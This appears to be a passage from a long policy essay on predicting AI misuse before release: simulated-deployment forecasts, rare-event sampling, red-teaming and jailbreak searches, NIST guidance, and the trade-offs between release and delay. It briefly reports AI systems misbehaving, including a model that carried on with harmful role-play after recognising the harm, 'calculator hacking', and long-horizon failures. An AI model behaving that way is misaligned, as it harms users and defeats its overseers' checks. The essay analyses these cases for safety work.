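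A new ability can also attract people who had no use for the old model. Conversations with a chatbot that cannot edit pictures will contain hardly any requests to undress someone in a photograph, even if many people would make such requests once it could. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They found that changes in what users asked caused less error than the differences in software, but they studied a series of fairly similar models and warn against applying that finding to a model with very different abilities.

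OpenAI met a version of this problem when its staff tried out a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access. In those cases the model itself misbehaved, but misuse of a new ability is at least as hard to find in old conversations, because it also depends on people discovering what the ability is good for.

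That discovery takes time, but the check on GPT-5.4 covered only two weeks, starting a week after release. Journalists reported people using Grok to undress women in images about seven months before such requests became a mass trend. Even for the older GPT-5 models, rates often varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next.

The researchers also used software to search the simulated answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody had listed in advance. The search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But they looked only for new ways the model itself might misbehave. A similar search for new kinds of misuse might have alerted OpenAI to something like the racist role-play that surprised it with GPT-3, if people had already been trying it with an earlier model.

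### Why rare acts do not appear in a sample

Suppose that one answer in a million gives real help to somebody planning a mass poisoning, and that a developer simulates 100,000 answers. The chance that the sample contains no such case is:

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

So the developer would find nothing about 90% of the time. At the same rate, a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about 1,000 cases a day.

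A sample would need about 3 million answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that occurs once in a million answers. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) state in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing a problem that occurs in 0.003% of answers. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

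Larger samples require more computing, and the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, a sample of 3 million will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real cases. The automatic count would then be about 11 times the true number, and someone would have to read all 33 flagged answers to find the real ones. That would be worth the effort for the gravest misuse.

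Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations in the sample and then correcting the result for their extra weight. This would help with rare requests that people already make, but not with requests that people start making because a model has a new ability.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

There is another way to estimate rare failures. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may work on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore calculated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer as safe or unsafe. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$:

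$$-\log_{10} Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that pace, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. A developer could therefore forecast, without having seen any harmful answers, that the riskiest prompt in 100,000 would produce one about once in 60 attempts.

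Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote the requests. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That margin is wide, and in the example it would cover anything from once in 6 attempts to once in 600. The forecast is still far more informative than a test that shows only that no harmful answers were found.

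The team checked the forecasts against a larger set of the same artificial prompts, not against what people did after a release. The method assumes that real users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test and will not learn from failed attempts. It therefore reduces the problem of small samples but does not account for users who adapt.

### What red-teaming finds instead

Red-teamers can search for dangerous requests instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

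SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of what such targeted testing can find. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to several versions of the model on 26 October, three weeks before the release. One version had its biology classifiers switched off so that the testers could examine the model's own refusals. It rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection behind the classifiers.

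A simulation based on ordinary conversations would probably have missed this gap, because so few people ask ChatGPT for that kind of help. SecureBio's result, however, doesn't show how many people would have asked. Red-teaming can establish that a kind of misuse is possible and roughly how much effort it takes, but not how often it will happen, because the testers choose the requests themselves.

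Which of the two matters more depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's safety report, the commentator thezvi writes that it hardly matters if a jailbreak can produce some hateful statements, as long as such answers are rare in practice. That is sensible for hateful statements, where the average rate is the right thing to measure, but not for biological weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe. OpenAI describes the simulation as adding to red-teaming and other targeted tests rather than replacing them.

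### Whether later forecasts have been checked

The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls for safety tests to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has only partly followed this advice.

In July 2026 OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise by 40%, from about 0.05% of answers to 0.07%, and bad answers about mental health to fall by roughly 40%. It found no other significant changes. OpenAI released the model because the rate of sexual content was still low. But on a service that gives 100 million answers a day, the increase would mean about 20,000 more such answers daily. The forecast is also less certain than it looks, because OpenAI used a lenient statistical test under which up to one category in ten could seem to have changed by chance.

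OpenAI had also published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but said it could not fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promised to prioritise such checks in future reports. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a simulation only to study how the model behaved on 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI's staff. It flagged serious misbehaviour by the model in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's section on forbidden content has no new forecast and no check of the July one. Two OpenAI reports from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also list tests with challenging prompts for forbidden content but give no forecast.

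The GPT-5.4 study therefore remains the best test of whether a developer can forecast rates of forbidden answers, and OpenAI did all the forecasting, grading and counting. Outsiders can do part of this. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The main study made the same comparison and found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. WildChat was much less reliable for problems connected with agents, which hardly existed when people wrote those conversations. An outside group could use WildChat to forecast how often a new chatbot will give forbidden answers, but it would need the developer's private records to check the forecast.

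## The argument over whether misuse can be foreseen

OpenAI could forecast GPT-5.4's bad answers because people used it much as they had used the model before it. Developers of a new kind of system have no old conversations to replay. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

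Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could easily correct once mistakes came to light, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem. OpenAI prefers to release AI systems gradually and learn from what users do. NIST, the American government's standards agency, has drafted guidelines under which developers would list and measure likely misuse before release. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that a developer usually cannot see the context that makes a request harmful, and that most defences therefore belong elsewhere.

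### Learning from real use

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of increasingly capable systems, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that even extensive research and testing could not predict every way people would abuse the company's technology. It said that keeping the best models on OpenAI's own service let the company design safeguards around the ways people actually misused them. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) added that gradual releases give the public and governments time to get used to each step.

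OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why the company no longer treats new models as it treated GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI was preparing for powerful AI to arrive in one leap, so extra caution with a weak model was useful practice. It now expects steady progress and believes the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

GPT-3 is good evidence for this view, because another year of analysis might not have led OpenAI to expect the racist role-play that appeared in real use. NIST has also moved partly toward this view. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, which it presented as support for securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates (NIST, 2026).

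However, developers learn from real use only if they monitor it and are willing to act on what they see. xAI made Grok's image editing available to everyone on X despite months of press reports about its abuse.

Learning from misuse also means that someone suffers it first. That may be tolerable for spam, but not for a biological attack. OpenAI accepted a version of this objection in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said the company would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing models, such as helping malicious people, came to outweigh the benefits. To make that change in time, OpenAI would have to predict some misuse before it happened. In practice, it tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, so its policy is less opposed to measuring danger in advance than the slogan suggests.

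### Listing misuse before release

The fullest official case for anticipating misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. The guideline recommends that developers start before training by studying "proxy models", which are existing models with similar abilities, to find out how often people misuse them, how much they help with harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards work.

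The next step is to write threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model would be useful for, and the harm itself. The developer then estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate should account for how many malicious people there are, what they want, and which other tools they already have.

A company planning a video generator in early 2025 could have used Stable Diffusion as its proxy. One profile might have looked like this:

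| Part of the profile | Example for a video generator |
|---|---|
| Who might misuse it | Someone with a grudge against a person they know, or a sexual interest in them |
| Chain of tasks | Find a photograph, get access to a suitable model, make a video, share it |
| Where the model helps | Making the video, which few people could do convincingly by hand |
| Harm | Humiliation, harassment or blackmail of the person shown |

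All of this was public knowledge by then.

Developers can sometimes identify a danger from a capability alone, before anyone has misused it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe two researchers who turned a drug-discovery program towards finding poisons. Within a few hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. The experiment showed that such programs are dual use. But the results were only predictions, and making and spreading a poison is much harder than identifying one.

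The institute acknowledges that misuse of general-purpose models is difficult to anticipate, and that developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from its size or training data. Testers often cannot imitate a criminal realistically without doing something dangerous or unethical. When a forecast is uncertain, the institute recommends testing the model more often during development and planning for stronger safeguards. It also suggests that developers compare their past risk assessments with what happened with similar models. This may be the most useful idea in the draft, because developers cannot know how far to trust their predictions without checking them.

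Some kinds of misuse are easier to predict than others. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the AI Safety Institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. It also asked for a way to report misuse after release, which would give developers the evidence they need to predict future misuse.

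The guideline is voluntary, and NIST appears never to have finished it. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the end of that consultation as the latest step.

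The government has since renamed the institute twice, and the institute's newer drafts focus on measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on how to run standard tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment from 24 November to 22 February. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term the institute has adopted.) NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers only what agents do without instructions, so it does not replace the guideline on misuse.

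### Putting the defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, begins with phishing. A phishing email may just ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

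The essay makes the same argument about other dangers. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology. Propagandists can have a model summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context themselves. This may work better than lying. The essay cites research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to put people off vaccines.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where attacks arrive. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which protect people whether a human or a machine wrote the message. They also want whoever hosts a model to monitor its use, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than any single request. They think red-teamers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that everyone else can prepare, instead of asking whether people can misuse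 a model, since the answer is always yes.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented. They now say that a developer can reasonably refuse to produce any nudity, whereas refusing to write any email would be absurd. The model cannot reliably identify misuse in either case, but refusing harmless requests would do more damage for email than for nudity.

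The dating apps that ran on Claude support this argument, since a single conversation looked like ordinary role-play. But the argument is weaker for agents than for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that carries out a whole break-in has much of the context that a chatbot writing one email lacks, including the target, the stolen passwords and the data it copies. More context also wouldn't have helped in the dating-app conversations where Claude identified the harm and carried on.

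Some of the essay's judgments about risk are also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor thought open models added little danger in the automated search for software flaws. By autumn 2026, an open-weight model could build working attacks on Firefox from public information. Their judgment may have been right at the time, but a developer who still relied on it in 2026 would have been badly mistaken.

They also predicted that developers would avoid building the strongest possible attacks in their own tests, because doing so would mean admitting to releasing a dangerous product. Anthropic did build such attacks with Claude Mythos Preview and published the results. They had overlooked that a developer could avoid this problem by restricting the model to vetted users, as Anthropic did.

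Engineers in other fields have long assessed machines in the settings where people use them, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety and contrast it with upstream work on what a model might do in any setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends some of that upstream work. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Its case is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer controls little except the model.

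### The trade-off between preventing misuse and preserving use

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to decide between these measures. They point out that nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also hinders some legitimate use, and call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To assess it, they multiply two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{harm prevented}}{\text{benefit lost}} = \underbrace{\frac{N_m \times h}{N_u \times v}}_{\text{value ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{t \times e_m}{f \times e_u}}_{\text{targetedness ratio}}$$

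The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. $N_m$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of misuses and legitimate uses, $h$ is the average harm of a misuse, and $v$ is the average value of a legitimate use. The targetedness ratio describes the safeguard, which affects a share $t$ of the misuses and a share $f$ of the legitimate uses. It reduces the harm of each affected misuse by $e_m$ and the value of each affected legitimate use by $e_u$. If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the safeguard prevents more harm than legitimate users lose in value.

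Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and that it does 500 times as much harm as a typical legitimate use does good. The total harm is then half the total good, a value ratio of 0.5, so withdrawing the system would be a mistake. Now suppose a filter blocks 60% of the misuses and 20% of the legitimate uses, a targetedness ratio of 3. The product of the two ratios is 1.5, which is above 1, so the filter prevents more harm than good. If misuse is actually half as common, the product falls to 0.75 and the same filter does more harm than good. A developer could therefore foresee the kind of misuse perfectly and still choose the wrong safeguard by misjudging how common it is.

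Anderljung and Hazell expect measures that act later, such as spam filters and prosecution, to be better targeted, because by then people know more about what the misuser has done. On this point they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. They think developers should restrict a capability when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions, since an attacker can strike almost anywhere and the damage is severe. A developer could meet the third by running a drug-discovery model as a service that withholds the most toxic results but lets approved researchers apply for them.

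Phishing is harder to restrict because a model cannot easily tell a fraudulent email from a marketing one. But its developer can record suspicious requests and investigate the users who keep making them. Keeping these records barely affects honest users and makes it easier to catch offenders later.

### Adapting society instead

Restricting AI models may also become less practical over time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. Rules for every model above a fixed level would eventually apply to small firms and even private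 individuals.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. They divide the possible measures into three kinds:

| Purpose | Phishing for a company's secrets | Manipulating an election |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: fewer attempts | Make employees' contact details harder to find | Make interference a crime; check that social media accounts belong to real people |
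| Defence: fewer successes | Train employees; limit who can open sensitive files | Warn the public; label or detect AI-made material |
| Remedy: less damage from each success | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Investigate openly; rerun the election in an extreme case |

Society has already adapted to some misuse. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. They also describe a Harvard student who used GPT-2 in 2019 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Officials took the comments seriously until the student explained where they came from. Partly in response, the federal government's public comment website now checks that a human is submitting each comment. This check was cheap, works against any model, and did not require restricting GPT-2.

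Nobody has a comparable fix for other harms. A teenager cannot guard against a classmate making a sexual video from an ordinary photograph of them, except by having no photographs. The school can punish the classmate and a website can remove the video, but only after the harm is done.

Adaptation also takes time, and people need to know what to prepare for before they can prepare. Bernardi and colleagues accept this and present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Markus Anderljung is an author of both papers. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic combined the two approaches by restricting Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair their software.

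### How much a developer has to foresee

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of foresight. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer can know that some people will use it for phishing. It cannot know how many, and it may never be able to tell which of two identical emails is fraudulent. NIST's method works best for predicting what kinds of misuse will occur, iterative deployment works best for learning how common they are, and the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor is mainly about the difficulty of recognizing individual cases, so all three can be right.

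The more serious disagreement is about what a developer should do once it knows what kind of misuse to expect. Under NIST's draft, a developer that has identified a risk should add safeguards in proportion to it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that knowing about phishing does not help if the only effective safeguard in the model is to stop it from writing emails. Negligence law leaves room for both positions.

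Misuse of Grok's image editing was easier to foresee than phishing. xAI could see the request, the photograph and the public thread, so it has little basis for claiming that it lacked context.

### Mistakes that a developer cannot undo

Iterative deployment depends on a developer being able to correct its mistakes, which it largely can with a hosted model but not with published weights. A developer following Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions would therefore offer a new ability through a hosted service first, and publish weights once people understand how misusers use it.

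Narayanan and Kapoor see less difference between releasing open and closed models, because if the main defences are outside the model, they will work about equally well against misuse of either kind. That is plausible for email scanners. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that monitoring is an advantage of closed models, and that open models add substantial risk of intimate images being made without consent.

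Even with a hosted service, a developer can't undo the results of earlier use, such as Mali's surveillance system, by withdrawing access. A developer that counts on correcting its mistakes should therefore ask how much lasting damage people can do before it notices a mistake.

### Who pays when the prediction is wrong

Under each approach, a mistake harms different people. If a developer releases a system and learns from its misuse, the first victims suffer the harm. If the developer blocks in advance whatever looks risky, it hinders honest users, as happened to programmers when Fable returned with a stricter filter. Defences outside the model take time and money from email providers, employers, schools and the public, most of whom had no say in the release.

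Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their proposal has this drawback. Because any image could now be fake, everyone has to judge evidence more carefully. They think developers, who profit from the good uses, should bear some of this burden, but say the law has no way to make them. The legal situation has begun to change since 2024, though the lawsuits against OpenAI and xAI are still undecided.

Credit cards show that costs can be divided differently. Anderljung and Hazell note that American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for a fraudulent charge to $50. Banks bear most of the loss, so they have a good reason to invest in security. A similar principle for AI would hold responsible whichever party can prevent a misuse most cheaply. That was clearly xAI for the sexualised images on X in January 2026, but it is more likely to be the email provider for a phishing email.

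### How hindsight distorts past cases

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read short accounts of unfamiliar historical events and estimate how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had learned the outcome rated it more likely than the others did, even when they tried to ignore what they knew.

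Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants read similar evidence but knew that the flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Materials designed to reduce hindsight bias made no significant difference.

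Any history of AI misuse can make the misuse look easier to foresee than it was, because it consists mostly of things that went wrong. Twitter users' treatment of Tay looks inevitable now, but Microsoft had seen millions of people in China chat with a similar bot without much trouble. The method that Amazon's researchers used on Fable also seems obvious, but the gap remained after all the testing before the launch.

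A better test is whether somebody described the danger beforehand, in enough detail for the developer to act. By this test, the abuse of Grok was clearly foreseeable, because journalists had already reported people making these requests on X itself. Misuse of the 2025 video generators was foreseeable too, since half of their licences prohibited intimate images made without consent. Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks for Fable, but there is no public sign that anyone had warned of this one.

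Even a written warning can mislead readers who forget the warnings that did not come true. In 2019 OpenAI and others warned about fake news from GPT-2, but little of it appeared. Someone who warns of 100 dangers will look perceptive if readers remember only the five that happened. This is another reason to follow NIST's suggestion and compare earlier assessments with events, including those that overestimated the danger.

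### A decision that depends on one estimate

Suppose a developer is considering whether to delay a model by a few months. Let $p$ be the chance that someone seriously misuses the model if the developer releases it now, and $H$ the harm this would do. A delay would avert a share $r$ of that harm, for example by leaving time for better safeguards, but users would lose a benefit $B$ while they waited. The delay is worthwhile if:

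$$p \times H \times r > B$$

This is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but includes $r$ because a precaution rarely removes the whole danger. If $H$ is 1,000, $r$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 7, the two sides are equal when $p$ is 7 ÷ 500, or 1.4%. A developer should release the model if it estimates $p$ at 1%, and wait if it estimates 2%.

| True value of $p$ | Harm a delay would avert, on average | Better choice | Cost of choosing wrongly |
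|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | Release | 6.5 |
| 1% | 5 | Release | 2 |
| 2% | 10 | Delay | 3 |
| 10% | 50 | Delay | 43 |

A twofold error in $p$ can therefore reverse the decision, and OpenAI's forecasts for a familiar product were often off by more than that. When $p$ is near 1.4%, though, a wrong choice leads to only a small loss. Releasing a model that is much more dangerous than it seemed can lead to a large one, whereas the loss from a needless delay is never more than 7.

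This makes uncertainty a reason for caution. Suppose the evidence fits probabilities of 0.1% and 10% equally well. Their average is about 5%, at which a delay would avert expected harm of about 25 for a loss of 7. A developer might instead settle on 1%, because it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, and release the model.

A small trial release that revealed the true figure would be worth up to 3.25, because half the time it would spare users a needless delay, a loss of 6.5. This is a simple version of the argument for iterative deployment. The argument fails if the trial users are too well behaved to reveal anything, or if the trial itself could lead to a disaster.

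The other quantities are no easier to estimate. If a competitor is about to publish similar weights, a delay may prevent only a tenth of the harm, and $p$ would then have to exceed 7% to justify the delay. Many critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 were in effect arguing that $p$ and $r$ were both tiny. A developer may also be tempted to count its own lost sales in $B$ and leave some of the harm to strangers out of $H$, which would lead it to release too early.

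Some specialists think a calculation like this should not decide whether a model is released. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised against basing the decision on a comparison between an estimated risk and a fixed limit. They wanted NIST to include capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities at which a model requires particular safeguards. A developer can test whether a model builds working exploits much more reliably than it can estimate the chance that someone will use them to shut down a hospital. But whoever sets the threshold still has to judge how much harm is likely once a model crosses it.
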